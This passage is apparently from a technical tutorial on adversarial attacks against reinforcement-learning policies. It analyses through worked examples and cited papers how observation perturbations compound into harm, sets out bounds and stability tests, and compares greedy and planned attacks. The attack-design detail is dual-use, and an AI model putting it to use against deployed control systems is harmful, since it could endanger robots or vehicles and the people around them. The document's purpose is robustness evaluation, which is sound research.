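- n(2) = 0.9 × 0.9 n(1)

The table gives the solution, along with the attacked value W, which comes from the Bellman equations with the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 swapped.

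| Position | V | One-step loss | Discounted visits under attack | Visits × loss | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.93 | 0.06 | 1.20 | 0.07 | 3.10 |
| 1 | 9.85 | 0.68 | 1.05 | 0.72 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 8.98 | 7.09 | 0.85 | 6.04 | 1.20 |

The unrounded products add up to 6.82, which equals V(0) − W(0). If the attacker pushed once from position 0 and then stopped, the victim would lose 0.06. The continued attack does about 120 times as much harm, and 88% of that harm comes from pushes at position 2, where the victim spends the fewest steps.

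A discount of 0.9 leaves out most of the attack's harm, because it gives little weight to anything more than a few dozen steps away. A victim that starts at 0 lasts an average of 1,020 steps before it falls if it is not attacked, and 3.6 under constant attack. The lemma also holds here without a discount, because the victim is certain to fall eventually and the leftover value goes to zero. One push then shortens survival by an average of 8 steps at position 0, 88 at position 1 and 808 at position 2. Weighted by the undiscounted visits to each position, these losses add up to the 1,016 steps of survival lost under constant attack.

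An attacker who minimises immediate reward has no reason to push at any position. Even the step from position 2 into the drop earns 1, because the reward depends on where the step begins. MinQ always pushes, because moving outward has the lower Q at every position.

MinQ, the greedy attack, is optimal here. If the attacker spared the victim for one step and then resumed pushing, the victim's expected return would be 3.72 from position 0, 3.62 from position 1 and 2.83 from position 2. Each figure is higher than the corresponding W, so sparing the victim weakens the attack at every position, and the attacked values satisfy the Bellman equation for W*. This result depends on the slips. Without them, positions 0, 1 and 2 would all have a value of 10, and MinQ would have no basis for making the first push.

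### Repeated losses and costlier states

The attack in the corridor causes a loss at every step and also moves the victim to positions where the next push does more harm. We can separate these two effects by calculating what the total loss would be if the victim kept to its usual states.

An unattacked victim that starts at 0 makes 8.98 discounted visits to position 0, 0.87 to position 1 and 0.08 to position 2. Multiplying these visits by the same one-step losses gives a total of 1.66. The actual harm is 6.82, so the remaining 5.16 comes from the change in where the victim spends its time.

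An evaluator would get 1.66 by recording normal runs, finding the worst perturbation at each recorded state and adding up the discounted losses in Q. This is about a quarter of the true harm, because the test never lets a perturbation change the next recorded state. Calculating Q perfectly doesn't fix the problem, since the evaluator still adds up losses over the states visited in normal runs instead of those reached under attack.

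Kakade and Langford call this discrepancy a "measure mismatch". They were concerned with training, where a policy may seem to have little room for improvement at the states it usually visits, while a much better policy would visit other states where the possible gains are large. For an attack, the mismatch means that a victim may look safe at the states it usually visits even though the attacker can move it to much more dangerous ones.

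Their analysis also shows when normal runs are enough. If the attacker acts at each step with a small probability α, the harm is approximately α times the sum over normal runs, with an error of order α². In the corridor, when the attacker pushes on a random 1% of steps, the harm is 0.018, close to the predicted 0.017. At 10% it is 0.31, nearly twice the predicted 0.17, and when the attacker pushes at every step, it is about four times the prediction. A single push rarely puts the victim in danger because the victim soon recovers, but frequent pushes arrive before it can recover.

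The sum over normal runs can also be too high. Suppose a victim stands on a ledge, earns 1 per step, and falls off permanently the first time it is pushed. With γ = 0.9, its value is 10. A push leaves it with only the current reward of 1, so it loses 9. Normal runs contain 10 discounted visits to the ledge, so the evaluator's sum is 90, nine times the victim's entire value. The actual harm is 9, because an attacker can push the victim off only once.

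In the lane example with a budget of one place, the two sums are equal. The loss is 0.45 at both the centre and the edge, so moving the car to the edge doesn't make the next perturbation more harmful, and all the harm comes from repetition. The corridor example also involves compounding, in which the harm per step grows because earlier perturbations have led to states where perturbations cause greater losses.

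### Upper bounds on the total damage

Computing the exact harm from the lemma requires knowing which states the victim will visit under attack. An upper bound avoids this requirement by assuming the worst case at every step. Suppose that no permitted perturbation changes the victim's action probabilities by more than τ in total variation distance, and that no reward exceeds R in absolute value.

The one-step loss is the difference between two averages of Q, one under the normal action probabilities and one under the altered ones. These averages can differ by at most τ times the gap between the highest and lowest Q. Every Q lies between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ), so the loss is at most 2τR/(1−γ). The discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives

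V(s) − W(s) ≤ 2τR / (1−γ)²

This is nearly the bound of Zhang and colleagues from the background section, but they give the constant as 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]. One term in their proof is missing a factor of 1/(1−γ), and adding it gives 2/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, the correction raises the constant only slightly, from about 19,800 to 20,000.

Zhang and colleagues derived their bound differently, by comparing rewards at the states of a normal run and then accounting for the change in which states the victim visits. For that change they relied on *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which expresses discounted visits to the states as fractions that add up to 1. The sum of the absolute changes in these fractions is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation distance over a normal run. In the corridor this limit is about 18, far above the actual change of 1.56 and the largest possible change of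 2.

*ACPO* (2023), a paper on training policies to maximise long-run average reward, gives a counterpart result for tasks without a discount. It replaces the factor 1/(1−γ) with a quantity that depends on how many steps the system typically takes to reach a state. The result requires an ergodic system, in which the victim can eventually get from any state to any other, so it doesn't apply to a corridor where a fall is permanent.

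Russo and Proutiere's bound uses the victim's own values instead of the largest values that the rewards allow. Write ‖V‖ for the largest absolute unattacked value in any state. Then

V(s) − W(s) ≤ 2τ (R + γ‖V‖) / (1−γ)

To prove it, let D be the largest difference between V and W in any state. Changing the action probabilities changes the expected immediate reward by at most 2τR. It can also lead to worse next states, which reduces the expected return by at most 2τγ‖V‖ if the attack then stops. If the attack continues, the victim can lose up to γD more. Hence D ≤ 2τ(R + γ‖V‖) + γD, and solving for D gives the bound.

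Since ‖V‖ can't exceed R/(1−γ), this bound is never higher than the corrected version of Zhang and colleagues' bound. It can be much lower when rewards are rare. If γ is 0.99, R is 1 and every state's value is between −2 and 2, the multiplier of τ is about 600 instead of 20,000.

Both bounds are too loose to be useful in the corridor. The attacker reverses a choice that the victim makes with certainty, so τ is 1, which makes the corrected bound 200 and Russo and Proutiere's bound 199. The largest actual loss from any position is 7.78, and since no reward is negative, the victim couldn't lose more than 9.93 under any attack.

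The bounds are loose because they combine several worst cases that can't all occur together. They allow for the largest possible loss at every step, even if an earlier altered action has already taken away all the victim's future reward. In the corridor, the loss at position 2 is large, but after a fall the victim has no more reward to lose. The bounds get looser as the horizon grows. With an effective horizon of H = 1/(1−γ), the corrected bound is 2τRH², while the greatest possible loss is 2RH. The bound is therefore uninformative once τ reaches 1/H, so if the horizon is ten times as long, the action probabilities must be ten times as stable for the bound to be useful.

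For very small changes, though, the loss can nearly reach the bound. Suppose a victim earns 1 per step until it chooses a bad action, after which it earns −1 on that step and forever. Let γ be 0.9, and let the attacker raise the probability of the bad action from 0 to only 0.001. The expected loss is 0.198, and the corrected bound is 0.2. Zhang and colleagues' printed constant would give 0.182, which is less than the expected loss. An evaluator could guarantee a smaller loss from such a small change only by knowing something about the environment, such as whether the victim can recover from a bad action.

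Russo and Proutiere also use their bound to argue that smooth policies are more robust. If τ is at most L times the distance between the true and false states, a perturbation of size ε changes the action probabilities by at most Lε, so the bound shrinks in proportion to ε. They expected this to favour policies trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions. They tested a planned attack with ε = 0.07 on MountainCar, a task of driving out of a valley. It reduced performance by 13% on a continuous version and 30% on the discrete version.

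The bound doesn't explain that result, however. A DDPG policy is deterministic, so any change in its action, however slight, moves all the probability and makes τ equal to 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the action, which makes τ roughly proportional to the shift for small shifts. Without noise, a smooth policy limits only how far the action moves. The lemma shows that the argument also requires Q to change slowly with the action, so that a small change in steering or torque causes only a small one-step loss.

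## Checking whether the environment amplifies or absorbs the harm

Repeated pushes became more harmful in the slippery corridor, while every perturbation did the same amount of harm in the lane with a budget of one place. The results differ because the victim and its environment together can shrink, preserve or enlarge a disturbance.

### A system with one number

Let x be the distance between the system's state and the state it would be in without an attack. At each step the system multiplies this distance by a, and the attacker adds a push δ of at most 0.1:

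x(t+1) = a·x(t) + δ

The factor a combines the effects of the victim and the environment. If the environment alone multiplies an error by 1.2 at each step, and the victim's correction removes 0.3 times the error, then a is 0.9.

If the state starts at 0, an attacker who always pushes it by 0.1 in the same direction produces a deviation of 0.1 × (1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹) after t steps. The last column gives the typical deviation (one standard deviation) when the direction of each push is random.

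| a | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 50 steps, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 1.1 | 116 | 13,780 | 26 |

With a = 0.9, each push loses a tenth of its remaining effect at every step, and the total deviation levels off at 1. With a = 1, each push keeps its full effect. With a = 1.1, the effect of the first push alone grows to 10.7 by step 50. A greedy attacker who maximises the next deviation always pushes in the same direction, which also maximises the final deviation.

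The harm also depends on how the deviation is penalized. If the penalty at each step is |x|, a push of a given size away from 0 adds the same amount regardless of earlier pushes, so the harm accumulates without compounding. If the penalty is x², a push of 0.1 immediately adds 0.01 when x is 0 and 0.21 when x is 1, so earlier pushes that move x from 0 to 1 make the immediate harm of the next one 21 times as large.

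### What stability guarantees

Control engineers call a system input-to-state stable if bounded disturbances can only move its state a bounded distance, and if the effect of its starting point fades. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a strong version of this property. It compares two runs of the same system and requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that the distance between them after t steps is at most

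Cρᵗ × (starting distance) + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ × (difference between the inputs at step k)

If two runs start in the same state and one receives pushes of at most δ each, they therefore stay within Cδ/(1−ρ) of each other. In the one-number system with a = 0.9, C is 1 and ρ is 0.9, which gives the limit of 1 in the table. The limit holds for episodes of any length and for both planned and greedy attacks.

The property has to hold for the closed loop, meaning the environment with the victim in control. The victim's policy can destabilise an environment that is stable when left alone, or stabilise one that is not.

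Stability limits how far an attack moves the trajectory, but an evaluator usually cares about reward. Simchowitz and colleagues connect the two for costs that change no faster than the state and action do. If the closed loop is stable and the policy's output changes at most L times as fast as its input, altering one action changes the total cost by at most C(2+L)/(1−ρ) times the size of the alteration. By the performance difference lemma, the harm of a whole attack then grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. This argument fails if the deviation can reach a state where the cost jumps. For example, a deviation of one metre that would hardly matter in an open field is fatal on a ledge half a metre wide.

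### Measuring instability with twin runs

An evaluator with a simulator can test for instability by running the victim twice, from two almost identical states. The average change per step in the logarithm of the gap between the two runs is the largest Lyapunov exponent. For the one-number system it equals ln a, which is −0.105, 0 and 0.095 for the three values of a in the table.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this exponent for policies on seven simulated control tasks. They displaced the state by 0.0001, followed the system for 1,000 steps and repeated this from 20 starting states. Every ten steps they reset the displacements to keep the gap small. Policies trained with SAC and TD3, two common methods for continuous actions, had negative exponents on three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. All the policies tested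 on the four harder tasks, which involved a walking robot and a running one, had positive exponents. In one example, changing the walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the run clearly different after 50 steps.

A policy can have a positive exponent and still succeed, as when two walking robots get out of step with each other but both keep walking. Young and Pugeault therefore also computed an exponent for the rewards. On the simple tasks, the states diverged but the rewards converged under policies trained with Dreamer V3, a method that learns a model of its environment. On the four harder tasks, the rewards diverged too, and for one walker a single small displacement could greatly reduce the total reward.

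An exponent that indicates stability doesn't rule out growing harm either. At a = 1 the exponent is 0, which Young and Pugeault count as stable, yet repeated pushes move the system further away at every step. The exponent also describes only tiny displacements, while an attack may cause large ones. Suppose the victim's correction can't exceed 1 per step in the environment with the factor of 1.2. Constant pushes of up to 1/3 leave the deviation at 3.3 or less. With slightly larger pushes, the correction reaches its limit and the deviation grows without end. An evaluator should therefore repeat the twin runs with displacements as large as the attack budget can cause.

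Young and Pugeault also tried changing the exponent by adding a penalty on diverging states to Dreamer V3's training. They report that the penalty made the policies less chaotic and more robust.

### Stopping the attack midway

Once the deviation in the last example passes 5, the victim can't return even if the attacker stops, because 1.2 × 5 − 1 is 5 and any larger deviation grows. When failures can't be undone, an early push can do harm that the victim's score at the time doesn't show. The direct check is to stop the attack at various points and see whether the victim can still finish the task.

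*Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The attack was a patch of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, at a fixed place in both camera views. The attacker optimised the patch beforehand and couldn't adapt it during the run. At chosen moments, the researchers restored the simulator to the state the robot had reached, removed the patch, and let the same policy continue for the remaining steps.

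They also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would do as much damage. In two comparisons, they added random errors to the robot's actions, matched to the average size of the errors the patch caused. One used a new random direction for each error, and the other kept one random direction for the whole episode. A third comparison used a patch with random content. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot went on to succeed at LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long manipulation tasks. Each chunk is eight actions, or 0.4 seconds, counted from when the patch first measurably affects the actions.

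| Attack stopped after | Optimised patch | Errors in changing directions | Errors in one direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 chunks | 77.9% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| 1 chunk | 70.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| 2 chunks | 64.9% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 5 chunks | 36.2% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 95.7% |

Without any disturbance, the robot always succeeded. After two seconds of the optimised patch, it recovered in only about a third of the episodes, although it absorbed random errors of the same average size quite well. This is good evidence that an attack can do lasting harm without planning, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers matched only the average error across all components of the action, so the patch may have concentrated its error on an important component, such as the gripper. Replaying the patch's typical error in every state would test that explanation.

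The policy could also learn to cope with some of the harm. Wu and colleagues trained an adapted version of the policy on states the attack had produced and switched to it while the patch was still visible. Switching one chunk after the attack took effect raised the success rate from 7.7% to 47.4%. The benefit was much smaller when they switched later, so even a defence that detects attacks perfectly may act too late.

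The test depends on restoring states exactly. Wu and colleagues found that the standard LIBERO snapshot leaves out the gripper's internal command, the latest observation and some variables that place objects in the scene. Without these, a resumed run can differ from the original before the evaluator changes anything. An evaluator should first check that a restored run reproduces the original actions and outcome. If the victim has memory, the snapshot must include it, because an old perturbation can persist there after the robot's position has recovered.

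### Unfamiliar states and the theory of imitation

A disturbance can also take a victim to states that were absent from its training. The network still outputs an action there, but it has not been trained to choose a good one. A critic trained on the same states as the victim has not learned to evaluate these new ones either, so a test that relies on it can miss this harm.

The closest worked-out account comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns from recordings of an expert. The learner's own mistakes play the part of the perturbations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose that every step costs between 0 and 1, and that at the states the expert visits, the learner chooses a wrong action with probability ε. Over T steps,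 the learner's extra cost is at most

T²ε

The bound has one factor of T because the learner might make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and another because it may not recover for the rest of the task. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 1,000 for a task of 1,000 steps, the second of which allows for failure at every step. In some tasks, the cost actually grows with the square of T.

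The growth is milder if the expert can recover. Let u be the most extra cost that a single wrong action can cause when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Measure ε at the states that the learner itself visits. The extra cost is then at most

uTε

If the expert needs only a few steps to get back on course, u stays small however long the task is. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the bound for 1,000 steps falls from 1,000 to 5.

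This applies to an attack with the unattacked victim as the expert and the attacked victim as the learner. Then ε is the share of steps at which the attacker changes the action, and u is the largest one-step loss at any state the victim reaches under attack, including the position beside the drop in the corridor. Even an attacker who changes every action can do at most uT of harm.

Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action at the states the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. The learner therefore trains on the consequences of its own mistakes. The guarantee still depends on u, so the method can't make up for an environment in which even the expert can't recover.

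### Exponential growth with continuous actions

These bounds count wrong actions, which works when the learner picks from a list. A learner that sets a motor's torque will almost never match the expert exactly, so ε is about 1 and the bound T²ε is uninformative. Simchowitz and colleagues show that measuring the size of the error instead doesn't remove the difficulty. They construct tasks in which the error during execution grows at least in proportion to 1.05ᴴ, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. This factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

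This is surprising because the environment in these tasks is stable, both on its own and under the expert's control. The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own environment but would destabilise the other. The recordings don't show which environment the learner is in, because the state never moves in the direction where the two differ. The learner's small errors do move the state in that direction, and any smooth policy that copies the expert well makes at least one of the two environments unstable. The result covers policies that are deterministic or add the same kind of noise in every state.

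If the environment is unstable without control and the state has enough dimensions, the growth can reach 2ᴴ for any learning method. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states remove the exponential growth, even for simple copying of the expert, as long as the expert keeps the closed loop stable. When Simchowitz and colleagues ran policies on one of their difficult tasks, further training reduced the error on held-out recordings but the error during execution rose. Random motor commands eventually did better than the learned policies.

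By contrast, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that a suitable training loss can remove the penalty for long horizons in some tasks with discrete actions. For continuous control, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the exponential result and studies two remedies, which are recording more varied data and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. Chunking worked in Simchowitz and colleagues' experiment because the environment was stable by itself and errors faded while the policy wasn't reacting to them. Chunking is not a reliable defense against attacks, though, since the robot policy in Wu and colleagues' main experiment used chunks of eight actions and still lost most of its ability to recover.

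### How an attacker differs from a learner's mistakes

The upper bounds also apply to attacks because they hold for any deviation from the expert, including a deliberate one, but they are much less reassuring. A good learner is wrong at perhaps one step in a thousand, while an attacker may be able to change the action at most steps. At that rate, T²ε is larger than the highest total cost possible in the task, and only a small u gives a useful bound.

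An attacker also chooses the direction of each error. In the one-number system, pushes in a consistent direction move the state four to seven times as far in 50 steps as random pushes. The gap between optimised and random errors is similar for Wu and colleagues' robot. An evaluator who adds random noise to a victim's actions therefore learns little about how it would withstand an attack.

The exponential results don't carry over as easily, because they depend on a learner that has never tried its own actions in the environment. A victim trained by trial and error has done so, and may have learned to correct the deviations that the recordings in the proof leave out. An attacker is also limited to ε in every state, whereas a learner's error is unbounded in states far from its recordings. The 1.05ᴴ figure therefore doesn't predict the effect of attacks on such victims. It's more relevant to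 robot policies trained from demonstrations, where an attack can trigger the learner's own compounding errors, which then continue without further attack.

### Decisive states and slow recovery

In many tasks, only a few actions have much effect on the outcome. A car can safely drift a little on an empty road, but not while passing a lorry. Perturbations compound when they lead the victim into such high-stakes states more often, or leave it in a worse position when it reaches them. The average one-step loss doesn't show this, so an evaluator needs the full range of losses.

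*RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019) reports trained attackers that reduced three policies' scores by 488 to 491 of a possible 492 points while perturbing only seven to nine steps per episode. Most of the perturbations came in the first steps. If failure ends the episode, an attacker that succeeds quickly has no later steps to perturb, so the timing is weak evidence that the early steps matter most.

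Recovery time matters because it determines how many pushes affect the system at once. With a = 0.9, the effect of each push has mostly faded after ten steps, so a push every tenth step never moves the system further than 0.15, whereas a push at every step moves it to 1.

In a short test, a system that recovers slowly can look like one that never recovers. With a = 0.99, the deviation eventually levels off at 10, but after 50 steps it is 4.0, not far from the 5 of a system that never recovers. A longer test makes the difference clear. If the harm at each step is |x|, doubling the test from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the total harm by 2.2 when a is 0.9, by 3.4 when a is 0.99 and by 4.0 when a is 1. Doubling it from 500 to 1,000 steps multiplies the total by only 2.2 when a is 0.99, but still by 4.0 when a is 1. A benchmark should therefore last several times as long as the victim takes to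 recover.

### Limiting how sharply the victim reacts

How far an observation attack shifts the action depends partly on the victim policy. A policy has a Lipschitz bound of L if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance. An attack of size ε can then shift the action by at most Lε.

Barbara and colleagues tested policies built to respect such a bound. The task was to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright with a torque between −1 and 1 newton-metres. The best strategy switches abruptly between the two limits, so a small error in the observation can reverse the torque. Without an attack, a policy with L = 4 performed almost as well as an unconstrained one, with average rewards of −157 and −153 respectively. An attack of size 0.11 can shift the bounded policy's torque by at most 0.44. Under this attack, the bounded policy kept the pendulum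 upright with some wobbling, while the unconstrained policy couldn't keep it up. The bounded policy also tolerated a 0.1-second delay that made the unconstrained policy fail.

Tightening the bound further reduced the pendulum policy's performance at L = 3. In Pong, a bound of 5 hurt the policy with and without attacks, though Barbara and colleagues suspect that it needed more training. The one-number system suggests a reason. If the environment multiplies errors by 1.2, a victim that corrects by less than 0.2 times the error can't stabilise it. Its small reactions limit how much the attacker can change its actions, but the environment amplifies every disturbance that does occur.

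The way a network enforces the bound also matters. In Pong, policies built with spectral normalisation, a common method that scales down each layer separately, never learned to win when L was 20 or less. Policies built with the more flexible layers that Barbara and colleagues favoured did learn to win under a tight bound. L alone therefore doesn't prove that a policy is robust or weak, so an evaluator should also run the closed loop.

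Giving a policy memory may also help. Russo and Proutiere found that policies with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, were harder to attack on two tasks with discrete actions. They had only one such policy per task, so the evidence is weak.

### The success conditions in STAR

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to derive general conditions for a successful attack. They use them to design STAR, an attack that concentrates its perturbations on important parts of the observation and spreads out the states the victim visits. Both conditions rely on a quantity δ, which has nothing to do with the pushes above:

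δ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ [ π′(a|s) − π(a|s) ]

Here π′ is the attacked policy and d(s) is the share of discounted time it spends in state s. The necessary condition is that δ does not exceed a multiple of the total variation distance between the two policies. If some rewards are negative, a sufficient condition for an attack to succeed is that δ is at least another multiple of that distance.

As printed, neither condition is useful. The probabilities in π and π′ each add up to 1 in every state, so δ is always zero and every attack meets the necessary condition. With any discount factor above zero, an attack meets the sufficient condition only if it leaves the victim's policy unchanged, and it then counts as successful only because the definition of success includes a loss of zero.

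The proof goes wrong when it takes the reward outside the sum over actions. Suppose an attack switches the victim from an action worth 1 to an action worth 0. The probability of the first action changes by −1 and that of the second by +1. These changes sum to 0 if they are not weighted by the rewards, although the victim has lost a reward of 1.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues infer from the second condition that an attack works better when it spreads the victim's visits over many states. The lane example shows that this isn't true in general, since the best attack with a budget of one place keeps the car at a single edge permanently. STAR may still work well, but experiments would have to show that.

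The paper's opening illustration is more instructive about recovery because it shows how the same environment can absorb one attack and not another. A four-wheeled robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. When the attacker spread the perturbation evenly over all the sensor readings, the robot strayed towards hazards, corrected itself and reached the goal. When the attacker concentrated the same budget on the readings from the front, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal. The illustration includes only one example run of each attack.

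### A short diagnostic list

- **Stability:** Run the victim twice from the same state, displacing one copy by as much as the budget could. If the gap doesn't close, repeated perturbations can build up.
- **Recoverability:** Stop the attack after different numbers of steps and let the victim finish. Include random action errors of the same size for comparison.
- **Unfamiliar states:** Start a separately trained policy from the states where the victim failed to recover. If it succeeds, the weakness is in the victim's training and not in the environment.
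- **Decisive states:** Compare the largest one-step losses under attack with those in normal runs, using rewards from actual runs wherever the critic has little data.
- **Recovery time:** Double the length of the episode, then vary the gap between perturbations. Harm that far more than doubles, or that rises per perturbation as the gap shrinks, means that the victim isn't recovering in time.

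## Estimating how far a greedy attack falls short of the best one

MinQ, the value-aware one-step attack, did as much harm as any attack could in the lane with a budget of one place and in the slippery corridor, but it doesn't always do so well. A short proof bounds the gap between MinQ and the best attack, but over long horizons the bound is too loose to guarantee much.

### MinQ as one round of policy iteration

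Policy iteration is a standard way to solve an MDP. It starts from any policy and calculates that policy's value in every state. It then picks, in each state, the action that would be best if the old policy chose every action afterwards. These choices form a new policy, and the two steps repeat until the policy stops changing.

In the attacker's MDP, the simplest policy is to do nothing, which means always showing the victim the true observation. Its value is V. The improvement step of policy iteration then picks the perturbation that gives the lowest return if no other perturbation follows, which is MinQ's criterion. MinQ is therefore the result of one round of policy iteration, starting from an attacker who does nothing. A second round would calculate the victim's return under MinQ and use it to improve the attack. In a finite MDP, enough rounds lead to the best attack.

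To see how much one round achieves, write TU for the return when the attacker makes one optimal perturbation and the victim then collects U(s′) from the next state:

(TU)(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s̃) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) U(s′) ]

The Bellman equation for the best attack is then W* = TW*. Let G(s) be the victim's return from s under a continuing MinQ attack. The proof has three steps:

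1. TV is the return if the attacker makes one MinQ perturbation and then stops. An exact MinQ attacker who may show the true observation never raises the victim's expected return, so continuing can't help the victim, and G ≤ TV.
2. If two functions differ by at most d in every state, then applying T to both gives results that differ by at most γd. The immediate rewards are the same in both cases, and the difference in later returns is discounted by γ.
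3. Therefore G − W* ≤ TV − TW*, and the right side is at most γ times the largest difference between V and W*.

In symbols,

max over s of [ G(s) − W*(s) ] ≤ γ × max over s of [ V(s) − W*(s) ]

The first step requires that the attacker be allowed to do nothing. If every perturbation must have the full size ε, this isn't allowed, and V is only an estimate of W* with an error of up to max(V − W*). For an arbitrary estimate with an error of up to α, *Upper bounds on policy loss* shows that the greedy policy falls short by at most 2γα/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 this bound is 18 times the initial gap, which is too large to guarantee anything.

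### Planning several steps ahead

An attacker can improve on MinQ by planning h perturbations together, assuming the attack stops after the last one. The attacker carries out only the first and then plans again from the next state. MinQ is the case h = 1. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that one round of policy iteration with h steps of lookahead shrinks the largest gap to at most γʰ times its previous size. The proof is the one above with T applied h times, and each application contributes a factor of γ.

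These guarantees are weak when γ is near 1. At γ = 0.99, MinQ might close only 1% of the largest gap between V and W*. The table shows how far ahead an attacker must plan to be sure of closing more.

| γ | Steps ahead to close half the gap | Steps ahead to close 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 2,302 |

Many benchmarks report undiscounted total reward, for which γ is 1 and the bound does not guarantee any progress, whatever the value of h. Even with a discount, the bound guarantees only that the largest gap across all states shrinks, so the gap at the state where episodes start may not shrink at all.

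Planning far ahead also takes a lot of computation. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) notes that the calculation may take time exponential in h. With three inducible actions per step, an attacker who plans ten steps ahead has 59,049 action sequences to consider. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) describes computation that grows only linearly in h, but it uses dynamic programming with a known model. Dynamic programming updates every state at each stage, so it's practical only if there are few enough states to list.

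Efroni and colleagues also analyse a softer limit on planning. In the attacker's MDP, this means planning as if the attack will continue after each step with probability κ and otherwise stop for good. MinQ corresponds to κ = 0, and planning the whole future to κ = 1. One round of this planning leaves at most (1−κ)γ/(1−κγ) of the largest gap. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, the attacker plans for ten perturbations on average, and the guarantee still allows 91% of the gap to remain.

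### A corridor without slips

The bound can't be improved in general, because the corridor from the earlier example meets it exactly when the random slips are removed. The victim then always moves inward unless the attacker pushes it outward. The rewards, the drop at position 3 and the discount factor of 0.9 stay the same.

V is then 10 at positions 0, 1 and 2, so a greedy attacker who pushes only when Q shows a gain never pushes at 0 or 1. An attacker who pushes all three times leaves the victim with a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

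| Position | V | W* | V − W* | Return under MinQ | Shortfall of MinQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.71 | 7.29 | 10 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.90 | 8.10 | 10 | 8.10 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 1 | 0 |

The largest gap is 9 initially and 8.1, or 0.9 × 9, after MinQ. MinQ reduces the gap only at position 2, which a victim that starts at position 0 never reaches. An attacker that plans two steps ahead also pushes the victim at position 1, which leaves a largest gap of 7.29, or 0.9² × 9. An attacker that plans three steps ahead finds the whole attack. In a longer corridor, the remaining gap equals the bound for every h too small for the attacker to plan all the way from position 0 to the drop.

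The performance difference lemma still accounts for the harm. The one-step losses along the best attack are 0, 0 and 9, and discounting the last by 0.81 gives 7.29, the full loss from position 0. The first two pushes are worth making only because of the third, which Q doesn't include.

### Errors in the learned Q

The greedy attacker fails here partly because of how it breaks ties. If it pushed whenever two actions had equal Q values, it would find the best attack by luck. Rare slips remove the ties, because they put a victim nearer the drop in slightly more danger. With slips on 1% of steps, an exact MinQ attacker pushes at every position, which is the best possible attack and leaves the victim with a return of 2.75 from position 0.

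However, the first push lowers Q by only 0.0007, from a value of almost 10. If the attacker's estimate is 0.0004 too high for the outward move at position 0 and 0.0004 too low for the inward one, the order of the two estimates reverses. The attacker then doesn't push the victim at position 0 and has to wait for a slip. The return under attack rises from 2.75 to 9.34.

It's possible to add such errors to the bound. Suppose the learned Q is never wrong by more than e. The attacker may then choose a perturbation whose true expected Q is up to 2e above the minimum, because one perturbation can look better than it is by e and another worse by e. Repeating that mistake at every step adds at most 2e(1 + γ + γ² + …), so

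max(G − W*) ≤ γ max(V − W*) + 2e/(1−γ)

Singh and Yee proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that errors of up to e in estimating the optimal Q lower a greedy policy's return by at most 2e/(1−γ). They interpret this as losing about twice the approximation error at each step, and warn that γ must not be too close to 1. The argument also applies to MinQ, although MinQ uses the victim's Qπ instead of the attacker's optimal Q. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.5 can add 100 to the bound, the largest possible return.

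In the corridor with rare slips, e is 0.0004 and the extra term is only 0.008, yet the error weakened the attack by more than six points. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the γ term already allowed a shortfall of about 8. An exact MinQ attack did far better than the bound guaranteed, and a tiny error removed that advantage.

### When the greedy attack is the best attack

MinQ is optimal if, in any given state, all the actions the attacker can induce lead to the same distribution of next states. This is true of a classifier labelling photographs, and it can also be true when the victim's other actions would affect the next state.

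MinQ can still be optimal when perturbations affect the next state. Efroni and colleagues note that a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy with respect to the optimal value function. So MinQ is optimal from every starting state if, in each state, the perturbation it chooses using V also scores lowest using W*. This can hold even if V is much larger than W*, and the order of the other perturbations doesn't matter.

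This explains why MinQ matched the best attack in the lane. With a budget of one place, the attack lowers the values of the centre and the edge by 4.5 each, so replacing V with W* lowers every option's score by the same amount. In the slippery corridor, the gap between V and W* varies, but both actions earn the same immediate reward, and V and W* both fall as the victim nears the drop.

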